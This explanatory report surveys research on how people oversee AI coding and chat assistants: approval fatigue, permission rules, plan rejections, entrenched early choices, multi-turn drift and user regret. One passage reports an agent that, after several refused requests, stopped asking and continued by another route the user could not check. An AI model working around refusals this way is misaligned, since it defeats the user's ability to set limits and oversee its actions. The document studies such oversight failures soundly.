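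Many Claude Code users avoid some or all of the approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Such a rule is delegated acceptance, but it can cover more than the user realizes. Anthropic points out that allowing all Python commands is in practice much the same as allowing any command, because a Python script can do almost anything. Someone who wrote the rule to avoid prompts for a test script has also approved in advance whatever else the agent writes in Python.

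### How the habit of approving grows

Practitioners say they are more attentive than Anthropic's testers were. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could pick several answers). About a third said they check which file the request names, and 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain higher privileges. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, which is the kind of request the practitioners say they would examine. The two groups are different, but people may also overestimate their own attention, as the pilots in the early automation research did.

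A third of the practitioners said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept making similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Otherwise, a tool that learns from a user's clicks could treat approvals given out of fatigue as permission to stop asking, even for actions the user never meant to delegate.

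Some evidence points to a slower change over months, though it comes from reviews of finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in public software projects during 2025. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, their approval rate for these changes rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell during the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

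The agents may have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. They lean toward habit as the explanation because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. A follow-up study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habit a little further. It examined the wording of the same reviewers' comments and found no decline in how varied, technical or actionable they were.

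Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in another study of public projects, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects adopted had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Both trends could be real, since more changes may get some review while experienced reviewers look less closely at each one. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that some trends in their data reverse under other, equally defensible ways of counting.

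### Careful with code, less careful with actions

An agent can read a file of passwords or delete a database and still deliver good code. Reviewing the code afterwards won't reveal this damage, and neither will running the tests, which some developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* treated as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write. Of these, 61% (64 of 105) still often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% (65 of 97) of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

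Of the seven types of action in the survey, developers were most likely to approve access to the internet or other outside services without a close look (36% often did so) and least likely to do this for the reading of passwords and other sensitive files (21%). They seem to adjust their scrutiny to the risk. Approving a routine web search unread is sensible enough, but approving the reading of sensitive files without a close look is much harder to defend.

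Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who like reading diffs may simply read everything closely.

Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, so they weren't compensating by checking the remaining requests more carefully. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters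 because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

These are self-reports, and people differ in what they count as "often" or "close review". If people overstate how carefully they review, the true shares are higher. The survey also doesn't show whether any of the approved actions did harm.

### Why users object to plans more often

No experiment has compared plans and permission prompts under equal conditions, so any explanation of why users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of prompts is partly guesswork. One reason is probably that prompts are more frequent. Anthropic estimates that they require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, whereas a session might have a single plan. At the reported rates, a user who sees one plan and 50 prompts in a session will reject an average of 0.39 plans and 1.5 prompts. Users may therefore reject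 more prompts than plans in total, while giving each prompt much less thought.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily make people more careful with the rest. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action and then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. Some of this difference is a selection effect, because people who had banned a kind of action never saw prompts for it. But the group with rules blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, even when the banned actions are counted as blocked. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk.

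Plans are also easier to read than commands. Anyone who knows the business can object to "write recommendations for the three largest categories", but judging a long shell command takes technical knowledge that some users lack. The comparison between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers fits this explanation, but the two studies differed in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it.

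Users have more reason to object to a plan than to a command. Almost any plan could be better, and changing it before work starts can save hours of work on the wrong thing. Most commands are harmless steps toward something the user has already approved, and refusing one just delays the job. Even a perfectly attentive user would presumably reject more plans than commands.

Finally, a plan gives users more to discuss than a permission prompt, where the command either runs or doesn't. In the system that *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, users can only approve a plan or have it revised, so someone who likes the plan but wants one more test has to choose revision. If the 39% rejection rate includes requests like this, many of the rejections are closer to ordinary conversation than to refusal.

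Refusing a command can also achieve less than the user expects, because it may rule out only that command. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set. A user rejecting a plan can make clear that they object to the whole approach.

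### The plans that users accept

A 39% rejection rate shows that many users do more than click through plans. It doesn't show that they examined the 61% they accepted. Let *e* be the share of all plans that users examined, and suppose they examined every plan they rejected. The share of accepted plans they examined is then

$$\frac{e - 0.39}{0.61}$$

If users examined 80% of all plans, they examined 67% of the accepted ones. If they examined 60% of all plans, they examined 34% of the accepted ones, and if they examined only the plans they rejected, they examined none of the accepted ones. The rejection rate is compatible with all three cases. These figures assume that users examined every plan they rejected, which is generous, because a user can reject a plan after reading one line or because they have changed their mind about the task.

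Rejections also don't show what a user was looking for. In He and colleagues' study, most people who could edit a plan did so, but they often changed the wrong things. A log that recorded only whether they had changed the plan would have made them look like diligent reviewers.

Revised plans also complicate the count. A user who sends a plan back twice and then accepts it adds two rejections and one acceptance, but may check the final version only for the requested changes. Suppose the manager rejects the complaints plan to ask for a chart, rejects the next version because the summaries are too long, and accepts the third. The manager has rejected two plans out of three, well above the average, but the accepted plan still assigns each complaint only one category.

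## How an accepted choice becomes hard to change

Suppose the manager learns that many complaints come from online changes that never reached the staff, and wants to sort complaints by cause instead of by department. Switching would have been easy on the day the assistant proposed its seven categories. Two months later it is much harder, because other people's work depends on the categories, the assistant keeps reusing them, and the manager may have forgotten that they started as a suggestion.

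### What the manager would have to redo

In this invented timeline, the assistant labels the 400 complaints and draws one chart on day 1. By day 10, it has labeled another 100, and the manager has shown the results to the directors and promised to cut delivery complaints by a quarter.

On day 30 the shop replaces its complaints email address with a web form. Customers pick one of the seven categories from a menu and cannot write a message. By day 60 the shop has received 300 complaints through the form. It has also signed a courier contract with a penalty for each "delivery" complaint and tied the billing team's bonus to the number of "billing" complaints.

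| What a switch to causes would affect | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to relabel from their text | 400 | 500 | 700 |
| Complaints with no text, where someone has to ask the customer | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Charts and reports to redo | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Colleagues who have to learn the new categories | 0 | 5 | 24 |
| Promises that mention the old categories | 0 | 1 | 3 |

This estimate assumes that the assistant does the relabeling and the manager spends 30 minutes checking a sample. Each chart takes another 10 minutes, each colleague 30 and each customer call 5. Switching categories then takes 40 minutes on day 1, 3 hours 40 minutes on day 10 and 39.5 hours on day 60, not counting the promises. Nobody approved the categories again during that time. The people who built the form and signed the contract made decisions only about the form and the contract.

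Delay also leaves less time to benefit from the switch. Let *b* be the minutes that better categories would save per day, *T* the number of days the shop will use them and *R(t)* the cost of switching on day *t*. Switching saves time overall if

$$b\,(T - t) > R(t)$$

With *b* at 20 minutes and *T* at 180 days, the left side is 3,580 minutes on day 1, when changing the categories would take 40 minutes. On day 60, the left side is 2,400 minutes and the change would take 2,370. A manager who keeps the old categories at that point isn't necessarily careless, even though they were a poor choice from the start.

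### How the assistant holds on to its first version

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The manager usually wants this, since a chart with different categories from the spreadsheet would be useless. It becomes a problem if the manager's needs change, or if an early reply contains a wrong guess about them.

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 tasks into pieces and tested how models perform when a simulated user reveals the pieces one message at a time. In one task, a boy wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that answers too early will answer three hours and then have to change this to the correct answer, five hours.

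The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop.

On the programming and math tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the earliest fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 out of 100, while those that waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. Harder problems might prompt earlier answers, so this doesn't prove that answering early lowered the scores. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the fully correct programs were 27% longer than programs written from a complete request, which suggests that the models were patching their first attempt.

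Repeating the request in the same conversation only partly helps. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full request and 59.1 when the details arrived gradually. A final message restating every detail raised the score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. Giving the same list of details at the start of a new conversation produced a score of 90.9.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and how the model interprets them, not to a lack of ability. This is compatible with the snowball case, where the model can do the arithmetic but has settled on the wrong problem.

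### What newer models do

Newer models do somewhat better. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average drop of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

How much accuracy a model loses when a user changes their mind depends on what changes. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which a simulated user adds details, revises them or moves on to a related task. On math problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% with a complete request, 97.0% after two revised details, 87.5% after two changes of task and 80.5% after six changes of all three kinds. Asking for eight categories instead of seven would be a revised detail, while asking which supplier to drop after a long conversation about departments is closer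 to a new task.

Models also differ. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), another test of long conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported an outdated price after several revisions because its own earlier replies still contained it, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. A training method described in *Found in Conversation* (2026) raised a small Llama model's score from 44.7% to 71.7% on tasks revealed bit by bit.

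None of these scores measures how much of the trouble comes from the model's own earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined this in real chats, with GPT-5.2 writing the next reply. In one chat, the user had asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. An AI judge found similar carry-over in 14.3% of 729 replies. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with filler text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested, though simply generating the replies again might have fixed some of them.

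A model's earlier replies seem to have a small average effect on its later results. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged." in 2,973 finished conversations by five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than when the model got the complete request at once. Most replacements changed nothing, but at least one improved the result in 63.7% of these conversations. Rerunning a conversation can improve the result by luck, but a check on one model found a gain beyond that.

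A few early replies therefore probably cause most of the harm, and the user can't easily tell which ones. In the complaints conversation, the reply to worry about is the first, where the assistant chose departments and gave each complaint one category.

### Getting the old choice out of the conversation

The manager might ask a second AI model to check the categories, but a reviewer that reads the whole conversation can pick up the same assumptions. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a reviewing model writes a new statement of the task for the assistant to work from.

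| What the reviewing model saw when it restated the task | Math | Code | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| The assistant's replies as well | 40% | 11% | 8% |
| No reviewing model | 60% | 16% | 4% |

Telling the reviewer to ignore the assistant's replies didn't eliminate the gap. These results come from single runs on small sets of conversations chosen because models had failed on them, so the exact percentages mean little. But on a full set of 107 database conversations, restarting from a task statement drawn from the user's messages raised accuracy from 56.1% to 75.7%.

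Deleting the assistant's side of a conversation doesn't always work. In simulated customer-service calls, it cut the success rate to zero because the deleted messages contained the results of the agent's lookups. The manager's request for a chart "by category and month" would also make no sense without the reply that listed the categories. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes that users edit the conversation itself, but most chat tools give them few ways to do this.

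The Decoder passes on a simpler suggestion to have the model summarize all the requests so far and to start a new chat from that summary. This works only if the summary separates the user's requests from the assistant's choices. If it includes "sort complaints into seven departments", the new chat begins with the assistant's choice written as the manager's instruction.

### Whose idea was it?

By day 60 the manager may sincerely believe that sorting by department was their own idea. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember whether an idea was their own or a chatbot's. Their 184 participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so that all four combinations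 occurred.

About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one they remembered, they said whether the idea and the sentence had been their own or made with AI.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Source of the idea remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% |
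| AI | Participant | 37.7% |

In the last row, people who had put the AI's ideas into their own words credited themselves with roughly six in ten of those ideas, which is worse than chance. This row is the closest to the manager's situation, because the assistant supplied the categories and the manager wrote the slides about them.

For those same ideas, participants rated their confidence at 80 out of 100 on average, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

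People make this mistake with human sources too. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research in which people alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences that an experimenter gave them, and later credited much of the material to the wrong source. The mistake was probably more likely in Zindulka and colleagues' own experiment than in ordinary work, because participants switched between working alone and with AI across 40 ideas that mattered little to them. The manager, by contrast, has one set of categories and can look up the chat.

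Also, the experiment measured only who got the credit. People may defend an idea more if they think it is their own, but the study didn't test that or whether they would reconsider the idea. The manager could remember that the categories came from an AI and still wrongly believe they had checked them. The 24 colleagues can't have forgotten that an AI proposed the categories, because they first saw them as the shop's official list.

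### Plans kept in project files

A written plan should make an accepted choice easier to change, because it records what the AI proposed. Coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code can save their plans as files, and some developers keep these files with the program's code. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 open-source projects for such files in May 2026.

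Abubakar and colleagues found only 85 plan files, in ten projects. Developers saved 78 of these once and never changed them. They revised the other seven later, but the paper doesn't report what they changed. Revision was about equally rare whether the saved change named an AI as co-author (2 of 27 files) or not (5 of 58).

The 92% figure doesn't show how many plans developers follow without question. Developers may correct a plan before saving it, and users of Claude Code send back many plans at the approval stage. A plan for a finished job also needs no updating, and Abubakar and colleagues describe most of the files as short-lived records of a task. The count excludes plans that developers deleted. One developer contributed 67 of the 85 files, so the figures largely describe one person's habits.

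The files' contents matter more for anyone who wants to revisit a choice. Of the 85 files, 54 had a section of implementation steps, but only 26 had one on architecture and design, and 21 had one on design constraints and decisions. None was mainly about clarifying requirements or exploring possible designs. A developer who opens such a file a year later can usually see what the agent was supposed to do, but may not be able to tell which choices had been open. An agent that reads an unrevised plan might also treat it as current, even if the work has since changed direction.

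### Does AI make rework cheap?

An early choice should bind less if an AI can redo the work in minutes. Ten years ago, somebody would have had to relabel the complaints by hand. At one minute per complaint, and with the other costs as before, the comparison looks like this:

| Time needed to switch to causes | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person relabels | 6 h 50 min | 11 h 30 min | 50 h 40 min |
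| The AI relabels | 40 min | 3 h 40 min | 39 h 30 min |
| Saving | 90% | 68% | 22% |

The AI's speed makes a choice easy to change on day 1, when nearly all the work is relabeling. By day 60, most of the work is phoning customers and explaining new names to colleagues, so the AI's speed helps much less.

Code is the easiest kind of work to redo, because an agent can rewrite a program quickly and tests can show whether it still runs, but changes can still break things. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six older models, including GPT-4o, through eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the programs lost some behavior that had worked before, and later rounds rarely restored it. Newer models appear to handle this better. In tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 solved 90% of 50 real programming problems after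 the user had revised two details, compared with 86% when it got the final version at once. But its score fell to 80% after several changes of different kinds, and some other models used up their allowed steps and solved none.

Missing data is harder to fix than a bad design. An agent can redesign an app's sign-up page in an afternoon, but if the old page never asked which country people live in, new code can't supply the answer for existing users. The shop has the same problem with the 300 complaints that contain only a menu choice. If it calls those customers, some won't answer and others won't remember what went wrong.

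Changing a commitment to other people requires their agreement. The courier may refuse to reopen the contract, or ask for something in return. The billing team may suspect that the new categories are a way of cutting its bonus. An AI can draft the letters proposing these changes, but it can't make the recipients agree to them.

The effort of changing a shared vocabulary is harder to estimate. After two months, staff say "that's a delivery one" without thinking, and a parcel sent to an old address goes to the person who deals with couriers. Half an hour of explanation per colleague, as in the example, is probably too little to change that habit. For a while, everyone would also have to translate between old and new reports.

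Fast production can make a choice harder to change. If the assistant can write a report in two minutes, the shop will have twelve reports built on the categories where it might otherwise have had three. People who think they can change everything later also have less reason to review the choice closely now.

The manager could avoid most of this work by keeping the department column and adding a second one for cause, which would leave the contract, the bonus and the old names unchanged. A message box on the web form would have avoided the largest single task, because the assistant could then have relabeled all 1,000 complaints from their text. The full switch on day 60 would have taken 14.5 hours instead of 39.5.

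## When users notice, question or revise

Switching to new categories would take the manager 40 minutes on day 1 but about a working week on day 60, so it matters when they review the choice. People usually review a choice they have accepted only when something has visibly failed or had an unexpected side effect, when the result conflicts with something they know, when the stakes are high, or when the AI system asks them to.

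### Failures and side effects that users can see

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest count of the reasons people step in. It sampled 500,000 cases in which a user stopped Claude Code mid-task, and Claude sorted them by apparent reason.

| Reason for interrupting Claude | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
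| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

These reasons cover 68% of the interruptions, and only the top one is clearly about the content of Claude's work. That reason covers both Claude's mistakes and facts it had no way of knowing. It also groups objections to a plan with objections to a detail, so the table can't show how often people interrupted because they doubted the approach.

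A long run can be a useful warning. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work, but some took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent had lost its way. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent starts doing "things I didn't even ask". But run time doesn't help users notice unsuitable categories in a plan, because those don't make the plan take longer to run.

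Outside programming, too, people step in when they can see something going wrong. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people did 400 tasks on websites with an agent they could pause or take over from. They often intervened when it clicked the wrong thing or kept repeating a useless action.

People mostly object to a coding agent's work after it has finished, and interrupt it much less often. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in roughly 3.5% to 5% of turns (a turn is one user message and the work that follows it). They objected after about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting a failure.

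People can push back often and still miss the faults that matter. In 41% of all sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer saved to the project. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, yet the saved code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when developer and agent wrote the code together. Some of the gap may come from differences between the projects, and the weaknesses were counted by an automated scanner. But a program with a security weakness usually runs normally, so nothing prompts its user to look for one.

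Side effects have the same limitation. A developer whose agent deletes a test log will notice the next time they want the log. If the assistant removes 30 supposed duplicates from the complaints, the only sign may be that the spreadsheet has 370 rows instead of 400.

### Conflicts with what the user knows

Seeing a result can remind people of requirements they forgot to state. Some of Guo and colleagues' participants asked the agent to buy a product such as toothpaste without naming a brand, and didn't realize they cared about the brand until they saw the agent choosing a different one from the one they preferred.

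The same thing happens with larger jobs. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then had them draw diagrams of how they supervise. One developer said a plan can't contain everything they intend, so the agent leaves things out or "fills them in by guessing", and the developer finds out only when reviewing the result. Another said most of their corrections were about something they had forgotten to tell the agent.

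This works only if the result shows something the user's knowledge can contradict. A manager who sees a chart of complaints by product might remember that the shop wants to drop a supplier. But the one-category rule produces an ordinary-looking chart, so even a manager who knows everything about the shop could fail to notice the rule.

Knowledge of the task does seem to help people get results from an agent. In the June 2026 analysis described earlier, Anthropic also had a model rate each Claude Code user's expertise in their task on a five-level scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce would count as an expert.

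A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's confirmation. Sessions "in trouble" had clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
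| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions in trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success, sessions in trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failed with no code written, sessions in trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

These figures compare sessions of the same kind, estimated value, month and subject, with users from the same broad occupational group. Most of the improvement occurs between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to help nearly as much as mastery.

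The analysis can't independently show that experts succeed because they notice and correct more of Claude's mistakes. Its expertise rating depends partly on whether the user tends to correct Claude or the other way round, so someone who corrects Claude a lot is more likely to get a high rating. The rating also depends on what the user asks Claude to verify, which is another form of checking. And since the model rated expertise from the whole transcript, a session that went well may have made its user look more capable.

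Testing people's knowledge before the session would avoid this problem. The comparison between occupations avoids some of it, because the model was told to infer a user's job from other clues, such as file names and vocabulary. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. A programming background therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, although a job title is weak evidence of how closely someone checks the AI's work.

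Verified success doesn't show that the design was right, because saved work counts as evidence of success, and people can save a program whose layout will cause them trouble for years.

### High stakes

Developers check an agent's work more closely when a mistake would be more serious. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, one developer reads and approves every line of code in serious projects, partly because colleagues make decisions that rely on that developer knowing how the code works. Another is happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

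That is sensible, but people decide at the start how careful to be, and the stakes can rise later, as they did when the shop signed a courier contract that depended on the manager's categories.

A previous mistake can make users more aware of what is at stake. Some of Guo and colleagues' participants stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, to prevent an error they couldn't undo, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat. Participants didn't step in more when they had chosen the task. On average, they took 0.9 of 7.0 steps themselves in tasks they chose and 1.6 of 8.7 in tasks the researchers set, though the set tasks may have been harder for the agent.

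Large jobs contain more choices that could go wrong, but they don't get more supervision per action. Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models and found that people were involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

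### Being asked

A question from the agent can reveal a choice the user would otherwise have missed. In Anthropic's data from early 2026 and earlier, Claude Code stopped to ask something more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request. The rest included requests for passwords and test results, which don't prompt users to reconsider a plan.

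Baumann and colleagues found far fewer questions. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two studies may define a question differently, and developers who publish their logs are unlikely to be typical users. What the agent asks about also matters, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

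Some developers arrange to be asked before any work starts. Besides observing the 19 developers, Park and colleagues analyzed 102 discussion threads from Reddit, with 12,912 comments, from the summer of 2026. They describe several ways to test a plan before handing it over:

- The developer tells the agent to interview them about the plan until nothing is unclear. One command for this has the name "/grill-me".
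- The developer drafts the plan and has an AI model look for anything missing.
- One model writes the plan and a model from another company criticizes it, and they go back and forth until they agree.
- Two models each write a plan, and then one of them merges the best ideas.

Developers also write down what the agent must leave alone, which files it may change and what counts as done. One developer treats any work outside the plan as a problem, "even if the extra thing looks reasonable on its own". This makes side effects easier to catch, because the developer doesn't have to decide whether each one is harmful.

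The interview looks like the best of these methods for choices the user didn't delegate. The manager could answer "Can a complaint belong to two categories?" in seconds but would probably never have thought to raise it. The interview still depends on the model detecting that there is a choice. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, since in the labelling experiment described earlier two models were closer to each other than either was to people. Neither model would have the information about the supplier. Written limits help only with choices the developer has already considered.

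Park and colleagues didn't test whether any of these habits lead to better results. They also picked the threads with the most material about supervision, so the developers in them are probably more careful than most. The 19 people they observed each saw a well-known five-stage model of supervision before drawing a diagram, and Park and colleagues accept that this may have anchored them.

The study suggests that developers put more effort into planning and reviewing finished work than into watching the agent. In a sample of 30 threads, the researchers marked 204 passages about planning, 366 about reviewing and 73 about watching. Several of the 19 developers described waiting as a separate stage, in which they do other work or, in one case, "just watch YouTube".

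Questioning a plan thoroughly could also weaken the later review. Several developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* judged the finished work partly by the quality of the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. If their questioning misses a bad choice, or the agent departs from the plan, they may be less likely to notice.

### What changes with experience

As people use Claude Code more, they approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to about 9%.

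Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users direct their attention better, monitoring the work and stepping in when something needs redirecting instead of checking each step. The rise in interruptions is evidence that they haven't simply stopped looking.

But interruptions could also rise while people check less. A user who approves each action can object by refusing one, whereas a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. A rough calculation shows how much of the change this could explain. Users refuse about 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's later figures. Let *n* be the number of prompts in a typical turn without automatic approval. If another 20% of sessions switch to automatic approval, the refusals lost outnumber the interruptions gained when

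$$0.20 \times 0.03 \times n > 0.04$$

which is true if *n* is above about 6.7. In the June 2026 analysis, Claude took around ten actions per user message, but not every action necessarily needs approval. The total number of objections could therefore have gone either way. Losing the refusals may not matter much for safety, given that paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of attention, for the same reason that an acceptance rate is. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats rising interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring and falling interventions among staff as a sign that Claude needed less help. Both interpretations may be right, since the count can depend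 both on how closely people monitor Claude and on how much help it needs.

Anthropic mentions other possible causes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users started with approval prompts by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the product to their taste. People who dislike working with little supervision may also give up before they reach 750 sessions.

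If users interrupt for the same reasons at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or corrections rose from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%, which would be a real increase in useful steering, though from a low base. If the extra interruptions came mostly from impatience with slow runs, there would be no such increase. A breakdown of the reasons by experience would help show which explanation is right.

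Experienced users probably both check fewer individual actions and get better at spotting visible problems. This approach works well when an agent is stuck in a loop, but it doesn't help them catch a choice that causes no visible problems. It may also work less well outside programming, where people often can't test a result by running it.

The February figures are for an older version of the product. New sessions on most plans now start with the automated check by default instead of approval prompts.

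### Regret after acting on the AI's word

Sometimes people have second thoughts only after they have acted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They focused on conversations that could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.

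One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person values, these ratings mostly measure potential. A user who repeatedly asks what to text a partner and sends the AI's wording would get a high rating for actions, even if every message said what they wanted to say. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself, which fits the idea that people can knowingly delegate a choice.

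| | Severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 76 in 100,000 conversations | 48 in 100,000 |
| Value judgments | 10 to 100 in 100,000 | None found |
| Actions | 10 to 100 in 100,000 | 18 in 100,000 |

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

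The ratings are approximate. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because two raters who picked levels at random would be that close 62.5% of the time.

To see how users felt, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got an above-average share of thumbs-up. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief, and most of these users seemed to go on believing it. The share was well below average when users had apparently acted against their values. This partly reflects how the researchers identified such cases, since one sign they looked for was the user expressing regret.

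The regret was mostly about messages that Claude had drafted or coached and that users had then sent to partners, former partners or relatives. The study's summaries, which paraphrase the conversations to protect privacy, include phrases like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Unlike the student described earlier, who regretted an email that an agent had sent without the student seeing it, these users sent the messages themselves and had a chance to review the wording. Many seem to have reconsidered it only after the other person reacted badly.

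A thumbs-up given right after a conversation is therefore weak evidence that the advice suited the person. The manager might well have given the seven categories a thumbs-up on day 1. Sharma and colleagues also consider their counts a likely lower bound, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

### Choices that leave no trace

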